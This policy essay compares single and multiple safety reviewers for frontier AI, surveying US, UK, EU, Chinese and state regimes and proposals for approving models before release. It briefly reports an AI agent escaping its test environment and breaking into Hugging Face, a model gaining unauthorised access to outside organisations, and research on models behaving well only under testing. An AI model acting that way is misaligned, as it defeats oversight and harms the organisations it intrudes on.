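# One gatekeeper or several: how the number of reviewers affects safety scrutiny of frontier AI

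## What a gatekeeper is, and who reviews frontier AI now

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies build such models, and before each release somebody has to judge whether the model is safe enough for the public to use. Until recently, the developer nearly always made that judgement. Governments now want a part in it, and they have to decide whether to give one body the power to approve, delay or block a release, or to have several independent bodies review the same model.

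Events in 2026 made the number of reviewers a practical question. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes both cases. In June, the US government used export controls to cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models. Illinois passed the first American law requiring outside audits of large frontier developers, the European Commission gained powers to enforce its rules for advanced models, and members of Congress proposed bills to create a federal regulator. Each of these government steps adds or strengthens a reviewer, and no single plan connects them.

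### Three meanings of "more reviewers"

A reviewer is any outside body that examines a model or its developer for safety, whether or not it can block a release. A gatekeeper is a body whose refusal is enough to stop or delay a release, by law or in practice. People who ask for more reviewers may want more bodies to examine each model, more bodies to be able to block it, or developers to be able to choose their reviewer, as companies choose their accountants.

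The number of examiners can easily differ from the number of gatekeepers. A country could have ten examiners and one gatekeeper, if nine examiners only send their reports to the tenth. It could license ten gatekeepers and still get one examination per model, if the developer picks one and the others never see the model. It could also have ten examiners and no gatekeeper, which is roughly the situation for American developers in the United States today.

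There are three basic ways to combine the answers of several reviewers. Under joint approval, every reviewer must say yes. A family adding a storey to its house may need planning permission from one office and a structural sign-off from another, and a refusal from either ends the project. Under alternative approval, a yes from any one reviewer is enough. A child who may stay out late if either parent agrees can ask the more lenient one. Under separate examination, several bodies examine and report, and one body decides. A house buyer does this when they order a roof survey and a wiring check, then make up their own mind.

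The choice among these arrangements matters because a reviewer can make two kinds of error. A miss is the approval of a dangerous model, and a false block is the refusal or delay of a model that is safe enough. Joint approval lets through only the models that both reviewers would accept alone, so it never produces more misses than either reviewer alone, and never fewer false blocks. Alternative approval lets through any model that at least one reviewer would accept, so it never produces fewer misses than either reviewer alone, and never more false blocks. Separate examination follows no such rule, because its effect depends on how the deciding body treats a report it dislikes.

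This logic makes the significant assumption that A and B stay fixed, so that neither reviewer becomes more lenient or stricter because the other exists. It also leaves open how much joint approval helps. If both reviewers would accept the same dangerous models, the second adds cost and catches nothing the first missed. A shared error is a miss that several reviewers make because they use the same methods, data or assumptions. In an evaluation monoculture, reviewers depend on the same tests and tools, so shared errors become the norm.

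Some failures come from incentives more than from method. Capture is lasting influence that turns a regulator away from the public interest and towards the industry it regulates. It can happen without bribery, because a regulator that learns the technology from a few companies and hires from them may come to see things as they do. Political steering happens when officeholders use a regulator for ends other than its stated purpose. Capture would mostly cause misses, while steering could cause either error, depending on whether the government wants to help or hurt a company.

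When a regulated firm can choose its reviewer, it may pick the one it expects to be easiest, which is called forum shopping. Reliance is when one regulator accepts another's findings instead of doing its own review. This saves work, but it also means that some of the reviewers on paper may never have examined the model.

### Who has which power

The table shows who reviews frontier AI as of December 2026. The last column shows what choice the developer has, because a reviewer is in a weaker position if the developer can decline it.

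| Reviewer | Power | Can the developer decline or choose? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Tests only | Can decline |
| US security agencies | Test only, alongside CAISI | Can decline |
| US Commerce Department | Can block foreign access, through export controls | No |
| AISI (UK) | Tests only | Can decline |
| AI Office (EU) | Demands documents, tests, can have a model taken off the market | No |
| Cyberspace Administration (China) | Can block a public service before launch | No |
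| California (SB 53) | Demands documents only | No |
| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | Demands documents only | No |
| Illinois (SB 315, from January 2027) | Demands documents; outside audits from 2028 | Chooses the auditor |
| METR, Apollo Research | Test only | Can decline or choose |

### Testers without a veto

The main public tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before the public can use them. Its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, which date from 2024, continue on updated terms, according to a spokesperson cited in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

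The centre gets deep access to developers' models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Staff from across government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of AI and national security experts from several agencies, and some of the work can take place in classified settings.

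The agreements' stated purposes include information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", and NIST mentions no power to hold a model back. An executive order in June also kept participation voluntary. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recounts that the White House had considered some form of government review before release, then settled for a framework in which companies may offer early access if they wish. When the government cut off access to two models that month, it used export-control law rather than CAISI's agreements.

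The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's technology department, works in much the same way. It tests models by agreement with their developers and has no statutory power to stop a release. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute.

Private evaluators depend on invitation even more. METR, a Californian non-profit, measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research, a London lab, looks for deception and hidden aims in models. The developer decides whether they get in, how long they have and how much of the model they see. Their leverage is that they can publish their findings, or threaten to. A company can still ignore a bad report, though doing so could do real harm to its reputation.

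### The European Union: a power to recall

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers over providers of the most advanced models. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required these providers to notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and to assess and reduce its "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, lists the office's powers from weakest to strongest. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. Under Article 93 it can call for corrective measures, up to the model's withdrawal. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide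 annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

Whether this makes the Commission a gatekeeper depends on the wording of the law. Under *Article 93*, as published on the European Commission's website, the Commission "may request" that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Because the Commission can back the request with a fine, it is close to an order. But the provider can settle by offering commitments to reduce the risk, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter. Providers also don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission can seek to have a model withdrawn without having approved its release.

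The Commission also intends to use this power sparingly. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission) calls technical dialogue with providers the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the powers began. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) considers it new for the Commission to publicly link a possible recall to particular incidents.

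In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. According to Constantin's summary of that report, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient. The models were still in testing, and some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the office's reach. If they are right, Europe's strongest powers apply only once a model is on the market, and don't cover harm it does during its developer's own tests.

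Staffing also limits the AI Office. It had 145 staff in July, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official in Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has asked for 38 more. It can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (Future of Life Institute copy), in force since 10 August, covers how the Commission appoints outside experts and obtains access to models. Even so, a team of this size seems unlikely to examine every major release in depth, so others will probably do much of the testing.

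Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice already commit to bringing in outside evaluators, CSIS explains, unless the new model resembles one already considered safe or they cannot find qualified people. The EU therefore has one enforcer for general-purpose models and a larger group of evaluators, some of whom the developer picks. Christoph sees an advantage in the single enforcer, because the 27 national authorities that enforce the EU's privacy law have applied it slowly and unevenly.

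### China: approval before launch

China is the clearest case of a legal veto. Under its interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, companies must register a service before launching it. They submit their own test results and keyword lists, and officials try out the model. By the end of 2024, the administration had registered 302 services.

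However, the technical standard that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 deals mainly with what a model says. Most of its 31 risks concern content against "core socialist values", discrimination, and breaches of commercial or personal rights. Very little of the standard covers help with weapons or escape from human control. A developer had to assemble at least 2,000 test questions, and the model had to refuse at least 95 percent of those that it ought to refuse. Registration is required only for services offered to the public in mainland China, so a model in a research laboratory, or one that a company offers only abroad, is exempt. China's system shows that a state can run a veto over hundreds of models, but it provides less evidence about whether such a veto would catch the failures that worried Western governments in 2026.

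### State laws: documents and, in Illinois, an audit

Three American states have passed disclosure laws for AI developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. These developers must report serious incidents to the state and publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk.

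In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then check their claims. For now the law relies more on trust than on verification, because outside evaluation is optional and a developer need only disclose whether it used any. Singer and colleagues think California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

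New York has gone a little further by creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to another firm, Davis Polk, the office will also be able to approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports. New York could therefore rely on federal standards, though only for this procedural matter.

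Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must have shown competence in frontier model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report, and sends the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

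The audit covers only the developer's compliance with the framework requirements, so a company that faithfully followed a modest framework would probably pass. The developer picks the auditor and could shop for a lenient one despite the rules on financial interest. An unfavorable audit does not stop a release. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which a company with revenue above $500 million could afford.

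From January 2027, SB 315 bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers business names, addresses, owners and contacts, and requires no judgement of the model. Developers can instead comply with a federal regime that the state finds at least as strict. Illinois, unlike California and New York, also requires that regime to include independent audits.

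State legislators have proposed stricter requirements. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The first version of the RAISE Act and a July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required outside evaluation. CSIS traces how both bills lost that requirement before they became law.

The three state laws are also less independent than they appear. CSIS attributes the similarity of recent frontier AI rules to overlapping groups of experts, companies and campaigners who worked on them at the same time. All three states use a threshold of 10^26 operations, which goes back to an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. If a dangerous model took less computing power than that to train, none of the three laws would cover it. This is plausible, since in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed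 three models above the threshold and about fifteen within a factor of ten below it. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 and can designate smaller models individually, so it adds coverage that a fourth state with the same law would not.

### Many examiners, hardly any gatekeepers

Suppose an American company is about to release a major model in December 2026. CAISI has probably had access to the model for some weeks, perhaps with experts from the security agencies. AISI may have tested it in London, and METR or Apollo Research may have examined it at the company's invitation. The company has published the framework that California requires. It must also report the model's systemic risks to the AI Office in Brussels, and if it has signed the Code of Practice, it may have hired another evaluator for that purpose.

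If one of these examiners finds a serious danger and the company disagrees, in most cases the company can release the model anyway. The Commission could later have the model withdrawn from the European market, and the Commerce Department could cut off foreign users if it were willing to use export controls again. China's regulator is the only one in the table with a standing right to refuse a model before launch, and leading American developers do not offer their models to the public in mainland China. For Western governments, the debate over one gatekeeper or several is therefore largely about how to create the first one.

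## The case for one gatekeeper

People who want a gatekeeper for frontier AI mostly argue that some gatekeeper is needed, and assume that one agency would hold the new power. Few have argued against having two. Their reasons still make a serious case for a single approving body, based on five arguments, about expertise, accountability, escape, secrecy and bargaining power.

### Five arguments

The argument from expertise is that few people outside the AI companies know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and a government can't turn those people into a working agency in a few months. A country that divides them among several agencies will probably get several weak ones, so it should put them in one. Bullock (2026), of the legal research institute LawAI, reasons similarly about the federal government and the states in *Congress Should Do Something*. Bullock thinks that AI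 could require serious regulation within ten years, possibly within two, and that only the federal government could carry it out, so it should start building the expertise now. Bullock's argument would also allow for two federal agencies, but they would have to hire from the same small pool. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), there are also only roughly five frontier labs, few enough that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

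Accountability depends on knowing who made the decision. If one agency approves a model that then does serious harm, Congress and the press know whom to question, whereas if four bodies approved it, the officials at each can say they relied on the other three. The decision should belong to one agency because an agency that expects to be blamed for a bad approval has a reason to be careful. But the public notices a disaster more readily than a useful model that arrived a year late, and an agency that fears only the disaster will tend towards false blocks.

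A refusal also protects nobody if the developer can get the same model approved by another reviewer. Developers have a lot of money at stake in each release, so some of them would try. Bullock expects something like this under the Illinois audit law, where the developer pays the auditor and auditors may end up competing to cause the least trouble. A single gatekeeper would leave developers no other reviewer to try. However, this is only an advantage over alternative approval, because under joint approval a developer can't get around one reviewer's refusal by going to another.

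Secrecy is one reason to have few reviewers. Someone who finds a way to get weapons instructions out of a model knows something dangerous, and may also hold a copy of the model. Every additional reviewer adds staff and computers from which the knowledge or the model could leak. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that hardly anybody would bother to steal a failed drug, whereas a thief could run an abandoned model. But a single agency that held every developer's secrets would be a very attractive target, so the argument depends heavily on how well the agency guarded them.

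The last argument is that a single gatekeeper would have more bargaining power. Frontier developers are rich enough to absorb most fines, but they need permission to sell their next model. Carpenter and Ezell describe the same dependence among drug companies, which earn most from their newest products. Even a very profitable company depends on the regulator's future decisions, and a good reputation with the agency can bring faster approval. An agency that controlled access to the whole American market would have this leverage over an AI developer, but a small state office would not. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's disclosure law by publishing a cursory, general safety framework. California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

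### How drug approval works

A gatekeeper needs evidence to make a decision, and in drug regulation the company has to produce it. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator requires a firm to test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go on to the next stage. This differs from the many laws that restrict entry to a market without requiring experiments, and from the many others that require tests but make nothing depend on the results.

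In the United States, a company first tests a new molecule on animals. It then registers the molecule with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and begins trials in people. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity in people who don't have the disease, and Phase II and III trials examine safety and benefit in people who do. The FDA follows the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company. The company then submits a very large dossier of trial results, manufacturing data and proposed labelling, and it can't market the drug until the FDA approves it. The company therefore bears the burden of proof. If the evidence leaves the agency unsure, the drug stays off the market while the company gathers more. After approval, the FDA can still order further studies or remove the drug from sale.

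American law put this burden on drug makers only after a disaster. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, recounts the case of Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that killed more than 100 people in 1937. Its maker had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring firms to submit evidence of safety, though it gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug. In 1962 it extended the deadline to 180 days and required clinical trials for effectiveness. An AI law would also have to settle whether a model goes ahead or waits when the gatekeeper runs out of time.

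The power to refuse also changes what a company learns before it applies. Left to itself, a company stops testing once it is confident enough to launch. The regulator probably wants more confidence, so the company has to keep testing. Suppose a developer would release a model if fewer than one in ten attempts to extract weapons advice succeeded, and the regulator's limit is one in a hundred. If every attempt fails, the developer needs about 30 independent attempts to be 95 percent confident that the model meets the developer's limit, and about 300 to be equally confident that it meets the regulator's. The extra 270 attempts may reveal a fault that the developer would otherwise have discovered after release. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of approval comes from these experiments rather than the agency's decision.

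*Certified Safe* would start the process before training, and takes its pattern from the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. It covers any model that a developer plans to train with more than some large amount of computing power. The steps are:

1. The developer applies for a training authorisation. It describes the model, the timetable and the abilities it expects the model to gain along the way, and the regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures.
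2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides draw up a "certification basis". The regulator lists the requirements for legal deployment one by one, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each of them.
3. After training come the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card with the conditions of use and the safeguards that must stay in place.

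The early start matters because a model can do harm before anyone applies to release it, as in the break-ins of summer 2026. A regulator that reviewed only finished products would have been too late to prevent them.

### The authors' own doubts

Carpenter and Ezell ask which conditions make drug approval workable, and conclude that frontier AI may not yet meet several of them. They do not recommend an FDA for AI. One condition is that the product stays the same after approval. A molecule does, but a developer or a customer can retrain a model on new data or connect it to new tools, and either can change how dangerous the model is. It is unclear which changes should require a new application.

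Another condition is knowing what to look for. Drug regulators have decades of data on liver damage and can estimate its probability. AI testers mostly look for dangers people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with regulators' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also cite research suggesting that training could teach a model to behave well in tests but differently in use.

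The regulator also has to see the tests. In the mathematical models of drug approval, the company starts out knowing more about its product than the regulator does, but both observe every experiment. An AI developer can run a test on its own computers and never report it. Even the FDA has trouble getting all the evidence it asks for. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

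Some of the conditions for approval look more favorable. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it could probably notice an unreported project. Carpenter and Ezell also suspect that approval works best in an industry with few firms, and frontier AI currently has few. They stress that nothing in their analysis proves approval impossible for AI, and they expect governments to learn from experiments with other rules first.

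*Certified Safe* is more optimistic but also lists several problems. A developer might use an uncertified model inside the company, where the regulator can't easily see it. Nobody has yet written a complete list of requirements for safe deployment or designed reliable experiments to test each one. A threshold based on computing power may also cover harmless models, and the paperwork could slow American developers down. Most of these problems would be as serious with several gatekeepers as with one. An incomplete list of requirements is worse with a single gatekeeper, though, because no other body could refuse a model that the gatekeeper had approved.

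### The proposals nearest to this view

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something close to the drug model. Their bill would have kept an advanced AI system out of interstate and foreign commerce until it met safety criteria under a Department of Energy programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The main proposals of 2026 each adopt part of this idea, but none of them is law.

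| Proposal | Who would test | Power over release | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Way memo, August | CAISI or licensed private auditors | A failed review keeps the model off the market | Not discussed |
| MONITOR Act, December | Private verification organisations | Release requires federal approval | Stay in force |
| SAFE AI Act, December draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block release | Stay in force |
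| Great American AI Act (GAAIA), June draft | Licensed private auditors | No decision on each release | Three-year override of laws on AI development |

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo setting out the view of the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory vetting because a company can leave a voluntary scheme, and because the June export controls made access to a model depend on the developer's relationship with the White House. Sexton leaves open who should do the vetting. CAISI, the government's testing centre, could easily use classified information and is already part of the department that runs export controls. But Sexton concedes that agencies can take years to make decisions while developers release models every few months, and that a president could misuse the power. Private auditors would be more independent of the White House, but the companies they audit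 would pay them.

The MONITOR Act is the only current bill that would require approval before each release. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A new regulator within the Commerce Department would decide whether to approve each release, but private organisations would do the testing. The bill therefore fits the argument from accountability better than the argument from pooled expertise.

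The SAFE AI Act does more to build expertise inside government. The draft text, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, came out on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the developer used them internally or released them, and models would have to meet federal safety standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities and require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. Their criticism is fair given the pace of AI progress, though CAISI would probably need much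 of that time to hire the evaluators.

GAAIA goes furthest towards a single national rule, but Sexton points out that neither it nor the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of it, requires anyone to decide before launch whether to block a model.

### One national rule or many

To make a federal reviewer the only gatekeeper, Congress would also have to override state laws, which lawyers call preemption. The argument for preemption is that a developer trains one model and sells it in every state. If the states disagree about what counts as dangerous, the developer has to satisfy all of them, and the strictest large state in practice sets the rule for the whole country. GAAIA's sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, argued for a single framework in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

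Even similar laws can differ in ways that matter. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the frontier laws of California and New York count a risk as catastrophic only if the harm would come from a single incident, while GAAIA has no such limit. A developer subject to both would have to assess some risks under GAAIA that the state laws don't cover. Still, the three existing state frontier laws are close copies of one another, so the concern about a patchwork of state laws is mostly a prediction about future ones. Preemption would also leave the EU's rules in place.

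For three years, GAAIA would override any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development includes deciding, before deployment, whether a model meets safety thresholds, so a state could not set up its own review before release. GAAIA would not override laws that apply to everybody or laws about what happens after deployment.

Bullock supports most of the federal half of this bargain. The Commerce Department could write detailed rules for auditors and set a minimum quality for safety documents, which Illinois and California can't do under their current laws. If GAAIA replaced only the state laws on catastrophic risk, Bullock would consider it a very reasonable compromise. But courts would probably read the override more broadly. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat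 because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law didn't allow the state to do. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state law that a company could obey only by changing how it trains a model, even if the law was written as a rule about use. Bullock expects the override to reach a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps state protections for children who use chatbots.

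Bullock worries even more about laws that don't exist yet. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and the override would stop them from acting on new dangers in 2027, 2028 and 2029. Congress might then leave a framework from 2026 in place long after it had become inadequate. Bullock considers GAAIA the best federal framework so far but, for this reason, harmful on balance as written. This seems a strong objection to GAAIA, but it is weaker against a bill with a real veto, because the states would get more in return for giving up their powers.

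Senate negotiators considered such a bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported a draft that would let the federal government block models and would override state AI laws. Two days later, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to the Senate asking for binding federal standards that states could add to. Political support has since shifted toward their position. Announcing the outline of the SAFE AI Act, Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Neither the MONITOR Act nor Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act overrides stronger state laws.

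### Staff, money and access

A legal veto is of little use to an agency that can't examine the models. The Institute for Security and Technology expects a gate to constrain labs only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. Sexton puts the centre's budget at $15 million and calls for at least $100 million a year, the amount in GAAIA's June draft. *Certified Safe* puts the cost of training one of the most capable models of 2024 at over $100 million. If CAISI split all of a $100 million budget evenly among five labs, it would have $20 million a year for each lab, to cover every model the lab released or used internally.

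Bank supervision is an example of intensive oversight. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners in American government agencies, and regulators receive hundreds or even thousands of indicators from each institution every quarter. There are thousands of banks and only a few frontier labs, so overseeing AI this closely would take far fewer people, though still more than the EU's AI Office could spare for testing.

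An agency with too few people can either read less of each application and miss more dangerous models, or make developers wait and block more safe ones. Having several gatekeepers would not shorten the queue under joint approval, since all of them have to finish. Under separate examination, however, other testers could take on part of the work.

Access is a separate problem from money. Carpenter and Ezell describe regulators who see only some of a lab's tests, see the original model but not a modified version, or never learn that the lab exists. Evaluators inside the company would help with the first two problems, but they would work every day beside the people they were checking, which carries some risk of capture.

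The agency's leaders also have to want to use its powers. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), GAAIA would let the Commerce Secretary appoint CAISI's director. Bullock notes that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. Bullock still thinks the legal powers are worth creating early, in case a later incident changes the government's mind.

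### What the case depends on

Whether one gatekeeper would be better than several depends on some factual claims that the proposals mostly assume:

- A well-funded team finds more dangerous faults than two smaller teams would find between them.
- Developers that can choose a reviewer choose a lenient one, and reviewers lower their standards to attract them.
- Outsiders can tell when an approval was a mistake, and the agency suffers for it.
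- Leaks depend more on how many bodies hold the secrets than on how well each body guards them.
- A single agency can refuse a powerful company, and can resist a president who wants a different answer.
- Congress will pay for enough staff to examine each model in the time allowed, and developers will let them see what they need.

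## Three cases for more than one reviewer

A single gatekeeper can approve a dangerous model without anybody noticing, fall behind the companies technically, or tone down its own test results to suit a decision it has already made. People who fear unnoticed mistakes tend to favour joint approval, where every reviewer must agree. Those who expect a government agency to be slow and outdated prefer licensed private reviewers that compete for clients. Those who worry about toned-down results want one body to test the models and another to decide.

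### Joint approval and the value of duplication

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication, which governments usually treat as waste. Redundancy here means duplicating a check or a part so that a second can do the job if the first fails. Landau described a flight on an airliner with a faulty rudder. The plane landed safely, and the pilot explained afterwards that other features of the aircraft had made up for the fault. Landau thought the airliner was reliable because it was "a very redundant system", and that public administration could learn from it.

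Engineers had worked out the principle in the 1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. *The power of aircraft hydraulic redundancy systems*, published by STLE, a society of lubrication engineers, recounts his finding that a redundant system could be more reliable than its parts. His basic method was to run the same data through several machines and accept the majority's answer. Landau makes a similar claim about government. Nobody can build an agency that never makes mistakes, but several imperfect agencies together may miss less than the best of them would alone.

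Suppose that a new model can help people break into the control systems of waterworks, but the federal reviewer's tests don't reveal this. If a state reviewer also has to approve the model and runs a different test that does reveal it, the state reviewer can block the model. Requiring more approvals also means that more safe models are blocked, since one reviewer that is slow, overcautious or under political pressure can hold up a safe model even if all the others have approved it.

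Landau also made an argument about how organisations learn, which Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), a blog post on American defence procurement, quotes at length. He wrote that managers who don't know which plan will work should run several competing plans "both simultaneously and separately". Any plan is an experiment, and nobody can tell whether it was a good one without something to compare it with. In an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", he added, "error could not be detected".

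This argument seems to fit frontier AI better than the airliner story does, because nobody yet knows how best to test a frontier model. If one agency approves 40 models and none causes a disaster, the agency may be competent or lucky. If two agencies review the same 40 models and disagree about six, at least one was wrong each time, and both can go back to those six cases to find out why. The agencies have to work separately, because one that has seen the other's draft may copy it. But the comparison would work just as well if one agency had no power to block a model, so the argument supports having more examiners but gives little reason to have more gatekeepers.

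### State, federal and foreign vetoes

Supporters of state AI laws reason much as Landau does, though usually without referring to engineering. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out that over the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them, with no outside standard to stop them. ARI therefore wants the states to keep their full authority until Congress has passed and implemented a strong federal framework. After that, federal law should displace state law only in the specific areas that Congress names, and courts should resolve any doubt in favour of the states. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states have made the same demand, signing a bipartisan letter against the override of state laws in the June draft of the Great American AI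 Act (GAAIA), according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

But ARI makes an exception for areas clearly connected to national security, which it lists as cybersecurity, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It would accept limits on the states in these areas if the federal framework were strong enough. These dangers are the main reasons anyone would want to block a frontier model. So under a good federal law, even a leading defender of state powers would allow something close to a single American gatekeeper for the worst risks. It would keep the states as a safeguard mainly in case the federal law is weak or doesn't exist.

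Foreign reviewers are harder for Congress to remove, but each can block a model only in its own market. A European refusal wouldn't stop an American company from selling the model at home or using it internally, nor would it prevent the model from being stolen. It would help Americans only if the company fixed the model for everyone instead of keeping two versions. That is plausible for a market as large as the EU, but much less so for a small country.

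The most serious objection to Landau's argument is that duplicates can fail together. Engineers call it a common cause failure when a single event disables several parts at once. A NASA paper, *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, states that no amount of redundancy can bring the total probability of failure below that of a common cause failure. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems. The aviation industry had considered this so unlikely that it had no training for it. The crash landing killed more than 100 people.

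The three systems were separate, but their lines ran close together in the tail. Reviewers may also be separate yet share a weakness. The three state frontier laws use the same computing threshold. Giving each state a veto would add three chances of wrongly blocking a safe model, but all three states would still miss a dangerous model trained just below that threshold. Joint approval therefore deserves support only where the reviewers look for different things.

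### Regulatory markets

Joint approval would require several capable government agencies. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, doubt that governments can build even one. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, a proposal that they first published in 2019, describe two shortages. Governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI. Companies have the skill but no democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. The proposal therefore leaves the goals to government and the methods to licensed private regulators. It works as follows:

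1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a broader principle where it can't set a number.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every company in the industry must buy the services of a licensed regulator. It can choose which one, and it can switch later.
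4. The regulator sets requirements, monitors its clients and can fine them.
5. The government checks the results. It can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients do badly.

Competition is supposed to attract investors and engineers to AI testing. Hadfield and Clark think that even if the government could hire engineers, they would have neither the incentive nor the support to invent new testing methods. A private regulator with a better or cheaper method could win clients around the world. In one of their examples, seven regulators check whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups of people. One country licenses all seven, another rejects one, and a third accepts only four. A company can pick a regulator licensed wherever it wants to sell, and each government can still turn away a regulator it distrusts.

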